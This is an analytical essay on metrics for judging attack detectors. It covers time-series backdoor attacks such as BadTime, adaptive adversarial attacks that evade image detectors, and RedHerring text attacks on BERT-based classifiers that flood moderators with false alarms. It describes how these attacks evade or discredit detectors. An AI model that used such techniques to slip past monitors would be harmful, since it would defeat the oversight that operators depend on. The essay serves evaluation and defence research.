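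This explanation fits the table less well. With a third of the steps attacked, a detector that flags nothing gets a class-averaged F1 of only 0.40. USAD would also have scored at least that much by flagging nothing, but its F1 was 0. A class-averaged F1 of 0 requires every label to be wrong, which is impossible with an AUC above 0.5. The explanation therefore works only if the researchers scored the two detectors differently. They don't give the thresholds or the averaging method in their description of the test, so we can only infer, though fairly strongly, that the detector with an F1 of 0.5 flagged everything.

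A reader used to other benchmarks could easily mistake an F1 of 0.50 for a moderate success. In the five anomaly datasets that Tariq and colleagues use, between 1% and 13% of the data are anomalous, so the baseline of flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.02 to 0.23, well below 0.50.

### Point-adjusted F1

An F1 near 0.5 can also come from a convention in time-series anomaly detection, the field that produced GDN and USAD. Anomalies there often last for many time steps, and a single alarm may be enough to alert an operator. Researchers therefore often report point-adjusted F1, which counts every step in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any of them. False alarms on normal data are still counted step by step.

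Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that random scores can do well on this measure. The reason is that a long stretch gives a random detector many chances to hit it. If the detector flags each step with probability q, the probability that it flags at least one step in a stretch of length L is

1 − (1 − q)^L

The DATUM Lab (2024) reports that in the single-variable series used for evaluation in its benchmark TSB-AD, anomalies last 321 steps on average and make up 4.5% of the data. If every anomaly had this average length, a detector that flagged 1% of steps at random would flag at least one step in 96% of the anomalies. Its point-adjusted F1 would be 0.88, while its ordinary F1 would be 0.02.

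BackTime's altered stretches are much shorter, but the adjustment could still change how to read GDN's score. A detector that flags 4% of steps at random will hit 36% of the 11-step stretches, which gives a point-adjusted F1 of 0.50. Flagging every step gives almost the same score under ordinary F1. The description of BackTime's test does not mention an adjustment, and one would make USAD's zeros even harder to explain, since it can only raise F1. But the random detector's score shows why a paper needs to state which F1 it uses.

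Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, which counts a stretch as fully detected only if the detector flags a minimum share of it. TSB-AD favours VUS-PR, which averages the area under the precision-recall curve over several tolerances for alarms that come slightly early or late. VUS-PR doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it still depends on prevalence.

### A second test, with a control

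In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) retested BackTime alongside their own backdoor attack, which targets longer forecasts. An early version of their paper also used F1. USAD's average F1 was 0.626 on BackTime and 0.193 on BadTime. Its accuracy, the share of correct labels, was 0.561 on BackTime and 0.131 on BadTime. Xiang and colleagues took the lower scores as evidence that BadTime was stealthier.

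An accuracy of 0.131 is strange, however, because it means USAD got 87% of the labels wrong. Reversing its labels would have made it a good detector. This could happen if nearly all the inputs were attacked and USAD missed most of them, or if nearly all were clean and USAD flagged most of them. The low accuracy would be a sign that the attack was stealthy only in the first case.

As of October 2026, the latest version of the paper reports AUC and TPR at an FPR of 5% instead of F1 and accuracy. Neither new metric depends on prevalence, and a detector that guessed at random would have a TPR of 0.05. An FPR of 5% is lenient, because a detector that checks an hourly series every hour will raise about 1.2 false alarms a day.

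The new version also includes a positive control, which is a change that a working detector ought to catch. Xiang and colleagues shifted the readings by three standard deviations at the positions where BadTime places its trigger. If a detector misses both an attack and the control, the problem may be the detector, and the missed attack is poor evidence of stealth. These are the results for GDN, with those for the two attacks averaged over six forecasting models:

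| Dataset | BackTime AUC | BackTime TPR | BadTime AUC | BadTime TPR | Control AUC | Control TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.597 | 0.054 | 0.502 | 0.050 | 0.976 | 0.858 |
| ETTh2 | 0.801 | 0.058 | 0.543 | 0.048 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| ETTm1 | 0.643 | 0.127 | 0.509 | 0.051 | 0.742 | 0.272 |
| ETTm2 | 0.641 | 0.029 | 0.632 | 0.043 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weather | 0.577 | 0.048 | 0.555 | 0.049 | 0.909 | 0.666 |
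| Exchange | 0.585 | 0.000 | 0.514 | 0.058 | 0.940 | 0.044 |

The four ETT datasets contain hourly or 15-minute readings from electricity transformers, and Exchange contains daily exchange rates for eight currencies.

At this threshold, GDN flagged BadTime's inputs about as often as clean ones. On ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm2, it also detected at least 86% of the control inputs, so the detector was working but still missed the attack. This is much better evidence of stealth than an F1 near 0 with no control. Xiang and colleagues attribute the result to the trigger, which starts from real stretches of data and stays close to the normal range.

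The evidence is weaker where the detectors missed many of the control inputs. GDN caught only 27% of them on ETTm1, and USAD caught between 21% and 57% across the six datasets. The control's shift of three standard deviations is also large, so catching it does not show that a detector can catch small shifts. Controls at one and two standard deviations would help show how small a shift the detectors can catch.

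### When AUC and TPR disagree

For BackTime on ETTh2, GDN had an AUC of 0.801, which suggests a fairly good detector. But at an FPR of 5%, its TPR was only 0.058, so it missed 94% of the attacked inputs and did barely better than chance.

This can happen when the most unusual inputs are clean. For example, if every attacked input scores higher than 80% of clean inputs and lower than the other 20%, the AUC is 0.80. But keeping the FPR at 5% requires a threshold above every attacked input, so the recall is 0.

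Because recall cannot fall as the threshold loosens, AUC and TPR together put limits on recall elsewhere on the curve. With GDN's figures for BackTime on ETTh2, recall must reach about two thirds by the time the detector flags half of all clean inputs. At an FPR of 10%, the same figures guarantee nothing beyond the 5.8% it already had. (These limits are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.)

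F1 would obscure this difference because it depends on the threshold. If a third of the inputs were attacked, GDN's F1 on ETTh2 would be 0.10 at an FPR of 5%. If the threshold were so low that GDN flagged every input, its F1 would rise to 0.50, even though it would be useless as a detector.

The control on Exchange has an even larger gap, with an AUC of 0.940 and a TPR of 0.044. The low TPR is misleading here, because GDN's recall must have reached at least about 75% by an FPR of 10%. GDN missed at least 95.6% of the control inputs at every FPR up to 5%, which accounts for at least 0.048 of the 0.060 by which its AUC fell short of 1. That leaves at most about 0.012 for the rest of the curve, and the shortfall would be larger if recall were still below about 75% at an FPR of 10%.

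GDN would therefore catch at least about three quarters of the control inputs if the operator accepted an FPR of 10% instead of 5%. Reporting TPR at two or three FPRs would show this. The TPRs for the two attacks on Exchange are also weak evidence about stealth, because at the same threshold GDN missed nearly all of the much cruder control inputs.

Xiang and colleagues consider an attack stealthier if its detection scores are closer to chance. By that standard, BadTime is stealthier than BackTime on every dataset with both detectors. But an attacker would rather have a TPR of 0 than the 0.05 expected by chance at an FPR of 5%. At that FPR, the detectors caught BackTime less often than BadTime in five of the twelve comparisons, although most of the differences were very small. BadTime has a clearer advantage in AUC, which is lower than BackTime's in ten of the twelve.

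### Damage and detectability side by side

BadTime also did more damage. Over 42 combinations of dataset and forecasting model, the average error against the attacker's pattern was 0.673 for BackTime and 0.288 for BadTime, a 57% reduction. Unlike INTARG's comparison with its baseline, this one includes forecasters trained on clean data, whose average error against the pattern was about 0.725.

By this measure, BackTime hardly worked. It brought the forecasts only 7% closer to the pattern, compared with 60% for BadTime. In 14 of the 42 combinations, BackTime's forecasts were further from the pattern than those of a clean model. But BackTime was designed for forecasts of 12 time steps, and Xiang and colleagues tested it on forecasts of 96. Their comparison shows that BadTime is much better suited to long forecasts, but not that BackTime is weak at short ones.

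Error against the attacker's pattern does not directly measure damage, because matching a pattern close to the truth would do little harm. The clean models' forecasts were 0.725 from the pattern on average and the poisoned models' were 0.288 from it, so the two sets must differ by at least 0.437 on average. The clean models' ordinary forecast errors averaged between 0.29 and 0.46, depending on the model, so BadTime moved the forecasts it targeted by roughly as much as a typical forecast error, or more.

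Even a perfect attack would not bring the error to 0, because the pattern covers only the first 52 of the 96 steps. The remaining 44 are compared with the true values, so the score includes some ordinary forecast error.

BadTime thus does more damage than BackTime and is, for the most part, harder to detect. But the detectors examined different data for the two attacks, because the attacks rest on different assumptions about the victim. BackTime's attacker poisons data that the victim will use for training, so the victim can inspect the whole altered series, including the triggers and patterns. BadTime's attacker trains the model for the victim, who never sees the poisoned training data and can inspect only the inputs that later contain the trigger, which alters 14 time steps in each of two variables.

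Xiang and colleagues gave the detectors what each victim could see. That is a reasonable way to test each attack in its own setting, but it does not show which trigger is harder to detect, because BadTime's attacker has more control and therefore less to hide.

The second test also made it harder for BackTime to avoid detection. Xiang and colleagues gave it the same 52-step pattern as BadTime, whereas the original test used 7-step patterns. A long artificial hump is probably easier to notice. On ETTm1, GDN's AUC for BackTime was 0.537 in the original test and 0.643 in the new one, and USAD's rose by a similar amount. On Weather, however, GDN's AUC fell from 0.645 to 0.577, so the longer pattern cannot fully explain the changes. Running the detectors on BackTime's triggered inputs alone, without the patterns, would give a fairer comparison of the triggers.

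A victim who cannot find the trigger in the data can still try to remove the backdoor from the model. Xiang and colleagues measure this with a removal rate:

Removal rate = (error after defence − error with backdoor) / (error of clean model − error with backdoor)

All three errors are measured against the attacker's pattern. A rate of 0% means the backdoor is intact, and 100% means the defended model is as far from the pattern as a clean model is. On ETTh1, further training on 5% of the clean data removed 52% of the backdoor's effect, and training on 50% removed 89%. On Weather, the same defence removed 20% of the effect with 5% of the clean data and 95% with half of it.

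Unlike F1 and AUC, the removal rate measures how much of the damage a defence prevents, but the owner of a backdoored model could not calculate it, because that requires knowing the trigger and the pattern. Ordinary forecast error cannot replace it, because it stayed within 0.05 of the clean model's under every defence, whether or not the backdoor survived. Other defences may not do much better, as *TimeGuard*, a 2026 study of backdoor defences for forecasters, found that thirteen common methods often fail on time series.

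## Image classifiers with detectors: counting attacks that both succeed and escape

An attack on an image classifier either succeeds or fails, so researchers can directly measure the joint success rate, the share of attacks that succeed and go undetected. Ranking detectors by F1 can give the opposite order from ranking them by this rate.

### Failed attacks counted as positives

Attacks on classifiers often fail, and the classifier still labels the altered image correctly. A detector's F1 score rises as much for flagging these failed attacks as for flagging successful ones.

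The invented example below has 1,000 clean images and 1,000 attacked images, 300 of which fool the classifier. Among the attacked images, detector A flags only the 700 failed attacks, and detector B flags only the 300 successful ones. Each detector also wrongly flags 50 clean images.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks flagged | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Failed attacks flagged | 700 of 700 | 0 of 700 |
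| Clean images flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Joint success rate | 30% | 0% |

Detector A has better precision, recall and F1, but it stops none of the successful attacks, so an attacker does as well against it as with no detector. Detector B stops every successful attack, yet its F1 is below the 0.67 it would get by flagging every input. Reporting recall at a fixed FPR would still favor detector A, since both detectors have an FPR of 5%.

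One fix is to remove the failed attacks before scoring, which would give B an F1 of 0.92 and A an F1 of 0. But the number of positives would then depend on how often each attack works. In the example, prevalence would drop from 50% to 23%, and the F1 of a detector that flags everything would drop from 0.67 to 0.38, so F1 scores for a strong attack and a weak one would not be comparable. The score would also leave out the classifier's resistance to attacks. The joint success rate avoids both problems because it divides the number of successful, unflagged attacks by the number of all attacked images.

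### Joint success, the undetected rate and SR@N

Malinin and Gales proposed the joint success rate in 2018. They observed that earlier work had scored detectors without considering whether the attacks succeeded, although an attack on a deployed system has to both change the prediction and evade detection. They plotted a version of the ROC curve that replaces the share of attacks the detector misses with the joint success rate, so the system gets credit when an attack fails to change the prediction.

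The single figure the paper reports from this curve is the joint success rate at the threshold where it equals the share of clean images flagged. This figure is harder to use because the threshold changes with every attack. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network that flagged its own uncertain predictions had a joint success rate above 90% against the stronger attacks, so at that threshold it would also flag more than 90% of clean images. The best model was a Prior Network, a classifier trained to give high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, that was also trained on attacked images. Its joint success rate peaked at 15%, with 15% of clean images flagged. Few operators would run either detector at those thresholds.

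In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) use the same quantity, which they call the undetected rate, but fix the threshold first. They argue that recall is not enough to judge a detector, because failed attacks don't need to be caught. Their detector reconstructs each image from the classifier's internal description of it and flags the image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of clean validation images, and did not tune it further.

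The experiment compared three classifiers of equal size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The first was a capsule network, which describes each possible class with its own group of numbers and redraws the image from the predicted class's group. The second was a CNN altered to work the same way, and the third was a CNN that redraws the image from all its groups at once. A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong class. PGD is closely related to BIM, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change to the image that causes a misclassification. Each cell below gives the ASR and then the joint success rate, in percent.

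| Classifier | FGSM, targeted | PGD, targeted | Carlini-Wagner, targeted | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 3 / 0 | 86 / 0 | 99 / 2 | 100 / 19 |
| CNN, redraws from predicted class | 16 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 89 / 8 | 100 / 28 |
| CNN, redraws from all classes | 37 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 47 | 100 / 63 |

The ASR and the joint success rate can favour different systems. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the capsule network 99% of the time and the first CNN 89% of the time, but only 2% of attacks on the capsule network both fooled it and escaped detection, compared with 8% for the CNN. The untargeted version fooled all three classifiers every time, so the ASR does not distinguish them, but the joint success rate ranges from 19% to 63%.

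Qin and colleagues also plot the undetected rate against FPR. With the detector switched off, the FPR is 0 and the undetected rate equals the ASR. As the threshold loosens and the detector flags more inputs, the curve falls, reaching 0 when the detector flags everything. The curve's starting height depends on the classifier and the attack, and how fast it falls depends on the detector. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of 2% can read from the curve what fraction of attacks would succeed undetected, which is impossible with an F1 score.

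*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports only one or two points on the curve. Its measure, SR@N, is the share of targeted attacks that both succeed against the classifier and evade the detector when the detector's FPR is N%. The paper calls this an attack success rate, but it is a joint success rate at a stated FPR. The paper explains that an SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images fool the classifier and the detector flags none, that all of them fool the classifier and the detector flags 6%, or some combination in between.

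They used SR@N to retest four published defences:

- The Honeypot defence plants deliberate weaknesses in the classifier and looks for attacks that exploit them.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second classifier on the activity inside the first.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier's answer with that of a second network, which sees a transformed version of the image.
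- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, as programs do when they search for hidden messages in images.

The table shows results for two limits on how much the attack may change a pixel, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Where Bryniarski and colleagues tried two attacks, it gives the result for the more successful one.

| Defence | Success rate in the original evaluation | SR@5, limit 0.01 | SR@50, limit 0.01 | SR@5, limit 0.031 | SR@50, limit 0.031 |
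|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

At the larger limit, every attack succeeded against every defence at an FPR of 5%. Even at an FPR of 50%, which Bryniarski and colleagues describe as an extreme upper bound, most attacks succeeded. The evidence is strong for the first three defences because the tests used the original designers' code and models. The designers of Honeypot and DLA also confirmed the results. The evidence is weaker for the steganalysis defence because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it and replaced part of it with a simpler component.

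### Why multiplying ASR by the bypass rate can fail

Many papers give only an ASR and a recall. Readers can estimate joint success from these by multiplying the ASR by the bypass rate, but only if success and evasion are independent, meaning that the detector misses successful and failed attacks equally often.

The product of the ASR and the bypass rate can be far from the true joint success rate, as the two invented detectors show. The ASR is 30% for both. Detector A has a bypass rate of 30%, so the product is 9%, but the true joint rate is 30%. Detector B has a bypass rate of 70%, so the product is 21%, but the true joint rate is 0. A therefore looks better than B by the product, as it does by F1.

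A different product is always correct:

Joint success rate = ASR × (share of successful attacks that go unflagged)

The bypass rate covers failed attacks as well, so it can't stand in for the second factor. Still, the ASR and recall do set limits:

ASR − recall ≤ joint success rate ≤ the smaller of ASR and (1 − recall)

If recall exceeds the ASR, the lower limit is 0. These limits are close together when nearly every attack succeeds. With an ASR of 99% and a recall of 2%, joint success must be between 97% and 98%. For both detectors A and B, however, the limits are 0 and 30%, so they don't help in choosing between the two detectors.

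Fooling the classifier and evading the detector are likely to be dependent, because the attacker must do both with the same small change to each pixel. Attacks usually optimize a weighted sum of the two goals. Bryniarski and colleagues argue that this often leads to what they call perturbation waste, where the attack goes much further than necessary on one goal and misses the other. Suppose a badly balanced attack leaves half of the images fooling the classifier but flagged, and the other half unflagged but correctly classified. The ASR and the bypass rate are both 50%, their product is 25%, and joint success is 0. To avoid this waste, Bryniarski and colleagues designed attacks that work on whichever goal an image has not yet met.

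Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the dependence directly by running a new detector on three adversarially trained classifiers, which are trained on attacked images so that they resist attacks better. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's numbers and do not appear in the paper itself.

| ASR | Recall | ASR × bypass rate | Measured joint success | Recall on successful attacks | Recall on failed attacks |
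|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.2% | 72.1% | 26.0% | 22.6% | 76% | 22% |
| 87.3% | 63.7% | 31.7% | 25.4% | 71% | 15% |
| 44.1% | 73.0% | 11.9% | 16.9% | 62% | 82% |

On the two weaker classifiers, the detector caught successful attacks far more often than failed ones, so the product overstates joint success. On the strongest classifier, the detector caught 82% of failed attacks but only 62% of successful ones, like a milder version of detector A, and measured joint success is over 40% higher than the product.

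The first and last rows have almost the same recall, so at the same FPR and prevalence they would also have almost the same F1. Yet the detector caught 76% of the successful attacks in one case and 62% in the other.

### Adaptive attacks

How often an attack both succeeds and escapes detection depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about the detector. Malinin and Gales tested this with attacks designed to change the predicted class without changing the network's uncertainty. The attacks reached their target class almost every time on an ordinary network, but only 45% and 40% of the time on the two Prior Networks. They concluded that adversarial attacks are not a great security concern when suitable measures of uncertainty are used, but called for tests with stronger attacks.

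Later results justify that caution. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) examined a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift towards another class. Its designers had reported a recall of 99% at an FPR of 1% on CIFAR-10. They had also briefly considered an attacker who knew about the detector and made the attack robust to noise. At one noise level and an FPR of 5%, Hosseini and colleagues found that the detector caught 99.9% of ordinary attacks, 48.8% of noise-robust attacks, and 2.2% of attacks made with a new method that imitates the scores of clean images.

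Every attack in these tests fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time, so at least 96.8% of the new attacks both succeeded and escaped. The noise-robust attack was also adaptive, but anyone who relied on it to test the detector would have greatly overestimated how well the detector worked. Hosseini and colleagues then trained a detector on examples of the new attack, which raised recall to 62.7%. Recall fell to 1.7% against an attack designed for that detector.

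The DLA results show the same problem. Bryniarski and colleagues ran two attacks on it, and at the smaller pixel limit one had an SR@5 of 37.4% and the other 83%. If they had run only the first, DLA would have seemed to stop most attacks. A joint success rate under an adaptive attack is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because a better attack may exist.

### The layer-inconsistency detector

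Yun and colleagues recently evaluated a detector this way. It is based on the idea that an attack often causes an unusually large change at a few of the network's layers. One part estimates the activity of earlier layers from the last one and treats large errors at a few layers as a sign of attack. The other part slightly transforms the image and checks whether the prediction changes more than the activity inside the network would suggest. The detector, which learns only from clean images, puts the two scores on a common scale and adds them.

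Yun and colleagues count joint success only among images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, which keeps the classifier's ordinary mistakes out of the total. They define robust accuracy as one minus the joint success rate. The term usually means how often a classifier is right under attack, but here the defence also succeeds when the classifier is wrong and the detector flags the image.

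These are the results at an FPR of 5% on CIFAR-10, with a pixel limit of 0.031:

| Classifier | Attack | Robust accuracy | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD, no knowledge of the detector | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | Adaptive attack from Bryniarski and colleagues | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary | Adaptive attack on the combined score | 20.7–23.4% | 76.6–79.3% |
| Adversarially trained | Adaptive attack on the combined score | 93.3–93.6% | 6.4–6.7% |

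The ranges cover three ways of weighting the attacker's two goals. On the ordinary classifier, joint success rises from under 1% to more than 75% when the attacker takes the detector into account. PGD already fooled that classifier every time, so the whole increase comes from evading the detector.

The detector alone does not explain the 93% robust accuracy in the last row, because the same combined detector reaches only 21% to 23% with a different classifier in the row above. Yun and colleagues do not report how often the last row's adversarially trained classifier resists the attack by itself, so a reader can't work out how much the detector adds.

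Some results suggest that robust accuracy on the adversarially trained classifier comes mostly from the classifier, not the detector. Raising the FPR from 5% to 20% lets the detector flag far more inputs, and it raised robust accuracy by 18 to 25 points on the ordinary classifier but by about 1 point at most on the adversarially trained one. A rival detector called BEYOND scored 19.5% on the ordinary classifier at an FPR of 25%, at least 25 points behind the new detector. On an adversarially trained classifier it scored 93.2%, only 1 to 2 points behind. Neither comparison is conclusive, since the adaptive attack may also fool a classifier less often when it has to evade a detector. Running the same attack with the detector's verdicts ignored would settle the question.

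Combining the two parts of the detector seems to help. Under the adaptive attack from Bryniarski and colleagues, each part alone had a robust accuracy of about 17%, compared with 33.7% for the combination.

The comparison with older defences is less reliable. Yun and colleagues list robust accuracies for Honeypot, DLA, SID and the steganalysis detector. These exactly equal one minus the SR@N figures for one of the two 2021 attacks, so they probably come from the 2021 paper. If so, DLA's 62.6% at the smaller pixel limit was measured against the weaker attack, and the stronger one would cut it to 17%. The steganalysis figures would also come from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, although the table's caption says CIFAR-10.

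### What joint success hides

The joint success rate is computed only on attacked images, so it doesn't count false alarms. A detector that flags everything has a joint success rate of 0% and a robust accuracy of 100%. The rate should therefore be reported with an FPR, as in SR@N. However, a low FPR measured in one setting may not hold in another. Yun and colleagues set their threshold for an FPR of 5%, then tested it on unattacked images of lower quality. The detector flagged 35% of noisy images and 79% of pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold on images of the same kind brought the FPR back to about 5% in both cases.

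Even at a low FPR, a detector can do more harm than good if attacks are rare. Without the detector, the classifier was right on 92.5% of clean images and 25.8% of images attacked with FGSM. With the detector at an FPR of 1%, the system gave a correct answer and no alarm on 91.8% of clean images, and its robust accuracy was 71.4%. If a false alarm is as bad as a successful attack, then by these figures the detector is worth using only when attacks make up more than about 1.6% of inputs. The best threshold also depends on how common attacks are. Of the thresholds Yun and colleagues tried, the one with an FPR of 1% gave the highest overall accuracy when 1% of inputs were attacks, and the one with an FPR of 10% gave the highest when half were.

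Joint success also doesn't distinguish between a classifier that resists an attack and a detector that catches it. In the MNIST results, FGSM had a joint success rate of 0 on all three classifiers, but it fooled the capsule network 3% of the time and the last CNN 37% of the time. The capsule network mostly gave the right answer, while the CNN relied much more on its detector. This difference may matter a great deal to an operator, because a correct answer lets the system carry on, while an alarm means someone has to check the image or do without an answer.

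Qin and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested the same systems on images with altered contrast and no attacker. The capsule network misread 92% of these images, more than either CNN, but its detector flagged every mistake. The last CNN misread 73%, and 49% of the images were both misread and unflagged. The capsule network was safer, but it gave a usable answer at most 8% of the time. Neither the joint success rate nor the FPR on ordinary clean images shows this kind of failure, but also reporting the ASR would reveal it.

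The joint success rate does not measure how much harm each success does. Mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as much as missing a stop sign, and the problem is greater still in industrial control, where the damage can vary continuously. SR@N is also not directly comparable with the robust accuracy in the layer-inconsistency study, even at the same FPR and pixel limit, because they define success differently. SR@N counts only attacks that reach a chosen class, whereas the robust accuracy counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, which is an easier goal.

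Some successes may not be classifier errors. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which evading the detectors often forces the attacker to change what the picture shows. For example, if an attacker wants the classifier to read a 0 as an 8, the altered image may look like an 8 to a person too. Qin and colleagues asked people to label images that had fooled the classifier and escaped detection, and people often chose the same class as the classifier. The researchers call such attacks deflected and argue that they are no longer adversarial. These attacks still count as successes in the undetected rate, so for this system the rate overstates how often an attacker can make the classifier disagree with a person.

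## Text attacks that trigger the detector and leave the classifier right

An attack that never fools the classifier has a joint success rate of 0, but it can harm the system's operator. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tests an attack that adds a few words to a text so that the detector flags it as an attack, while the text classifier still labels it correctly and its meaning stays the same for a human reader.

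The purpose of these attacks is to discredit the detector. Rusert imagines a company that filters spam with a classifier and has a human moderator check every message the detector flags. A spammer who can't get past the detector starts sending harmless messages that set it off. Each time, the moderator finds that the message was harmless and the classifier was right. If the company abandons the detector, the spammer's ordinary attacks work again. The idea is older than this study. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) already uses the name "red herring" for an attack that sends junk data to cause false alarms.

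### False alarms on four datasets

Rusert used news texts sorted by topic (AG News) and three sets of film reviews sorted into positive and negative (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2). Each dataset had three or four classifiers, all built on pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. Rusert paired them with three detectors:

- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier then becomes much less confident in its answer. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, designed it after finding that attacks tend to swap common words for rarer ones.
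- WDR removes each word in turn and records how the classifier's scores change. A second program, trained on attacked and clean texts, judges the pattern. It comes from Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*
- UAPAD shifts the classifier's internal representation of the text in a fixed direction and flags the text if the label changes. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, based it on the idea that attacked texts lie closer to the boundary between classes.

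All three detect signs that a small change could change the classifier's answer. An added word can produce these signs without changing the answer. In one film review, the attack changed "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh". WDR flagged the new version with a confidence of 0.80, while the classifier gave the right label with a confidence of 0.93.

The table shows the share of texts each detector flagged before and after the attack. The figures are averages over three classifiers per dataset, calculated from Rusert's accuracy scores.

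| Dataset | FGWS | WDR | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 17% → 65% | 13% → 39% | 13% → 58% |
| IMDB | 11% → 82% | 14% → 34% | 23% → 44% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 16% → 86% | 34% → 88% | 25% → 74% |
| SST-2 | 26% → 85% | 37% → 92% | 33% → 74% |

Rusert reports false positive rates of 40–80% for FGWS, 12–69% for WDR and 19–52% for UAPAD. But almost all the figures behind these ranges equal the drop in the detector's accuracy, so they measure the increase in the false positive rate rather than the rate itself. On AG News with the ALBERT classifier, for example, Rusert lists 50.4% for FGWS, which is the increase from 18.1% of texts flagged before the attack to 68.5% after it. The actual rates after the attack were 61–97% for FGWS, 25–96% for WDR and 35–83% for UAPAD.

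That 68.5% is 685 of 1,000 texts, and the classifier labelled 673 of the 685 correctly. Classifier accuracy did not fall in any of the main tests. It rose by an average of 3 points in the attacks on WDR and nearly 8 in the attacks on the other two detectors, because the attack rejects added words that lead to a wrong label.

Some detectors were already unreliable before the attack. With ALBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, WDR flagged 45% of unaltered texts, and its accuracy on equal numbers of attacked and unaltered texts was 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A moderator would have had little reason to trust it even without the attack. Mozes and colleagues, who designed FGWS, set its threshold to flag at most 10% of unaltered validation texts, but in Rusert's tests it flagged more than 10% of unaltered texts in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and classifier. A stricter threshold would probably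 have reduced the false alarms on altered texts too.

Rusert also asked three people to judge 120 texts, each shown with the classifier's and the detector's labels. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from PWWS, an ordinary attack, and 41% of RedHerring texts. This supports the claim that the attack makes people distrust the detector, but the sample is small and the annotators often disagreed with each other. The study also measured agreement on individual texts, whereas the attack is supposed to work by reducing trust over weeks or months.

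### The effect on F1

Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 real attacks and 50 of 1,000 other texts. Its F1 is 1,800/1,950, or 0.92. If someone alters the other texts so that the detector flags 600 of them, F1 drops to 1,800/2,500, or 0.72, not far above the 0.67 it would get by flagging every text. The classifier's answers don't change. Recall is still 0.90, so the drop comes entirely from precision, which falls from 0.95 to 0.60. A lower F1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that harmful attacks have become harder to detect. A loss of precision may also explain some of INTARG's low scores.

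Rusert reports accuracy instead of F1, but F1 can be estimated from the results for FGWS and ALBERT on AG News. Accuracy was 89.8% on equal numbers of PWWS attacks and unaltered texts, and 81.9% on unaltered texts alone. If both tests used the same unaltered texts, recall was about 98%. Replacing the unaltered texts with their RedHerring versions would then lower F1 from 0.91 to 0.73, close to the invented example.

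### Whether an altered but harmless text is an attack

F1 falls only because Rusert counts the altered texts as clean. The designers of the three detectors do not all label such texts that way. Mosca and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that changes the classifier's prediction, so a RedHerring text would not qualify. Mozes and colleagues compute recall on successful attacks and the false positive rate on unaltered texts, which excludes altered texts that the classifier gets right. Gao and colleagues run one test with successful attacks only and a harder one that also counts unsuccessful attacks as positives. In the harder test, an alarm on a RedHerring text would be correct.

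Extending the example shows how much this choice matters. The test now contains 1,000 real attacks, 1,000 unaltered texts and 1,000 RedHerring texts. In every case, the detector flags 900 of the real attacks and 50 of the unaltered texts.

| RedHerring texts flagged | F1 if they count as clean | F1 if they count as attacks | F1 if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
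| 900 of 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flag-everything baseline | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

As the attack triggers more alarms, F1 falls if the altered texts are labelled as non-attacks and rises if they are labelled as attacks. Under the second labelling, the detector would get its best score when the attacker succeeds most often.

Labelling can also change which detector scores higher. Gao and colleagues tested FGWS and UAPAD on PWWS attacks against IMDB reviews. When only successful attacks counted as positives, FGWS had an F1 of 0.740 and UAPAD 0.733. When unsuccessful attacks also counted, FGWS dropped to 0.498 and UAPAD rose to 0.768. One likely reason is that FGWS looks for words that the classifier's answer depends on, and a failed attack may not contain any.

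For a company that only wants correct labels, RedHerring texts should count as clean, because a moderator has nothing to correct and the alarm wastes time. Counting them as adversarial makes more sense if the goal is to keep manipulated text out of a dataset. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a firm that collects film reviews to learn what the public thinks. The firm would want to discard an attacker's review even if the classifier labels it correctly, because it does not represent the public. A security team looking for the account behind an attack would also want the alarm.

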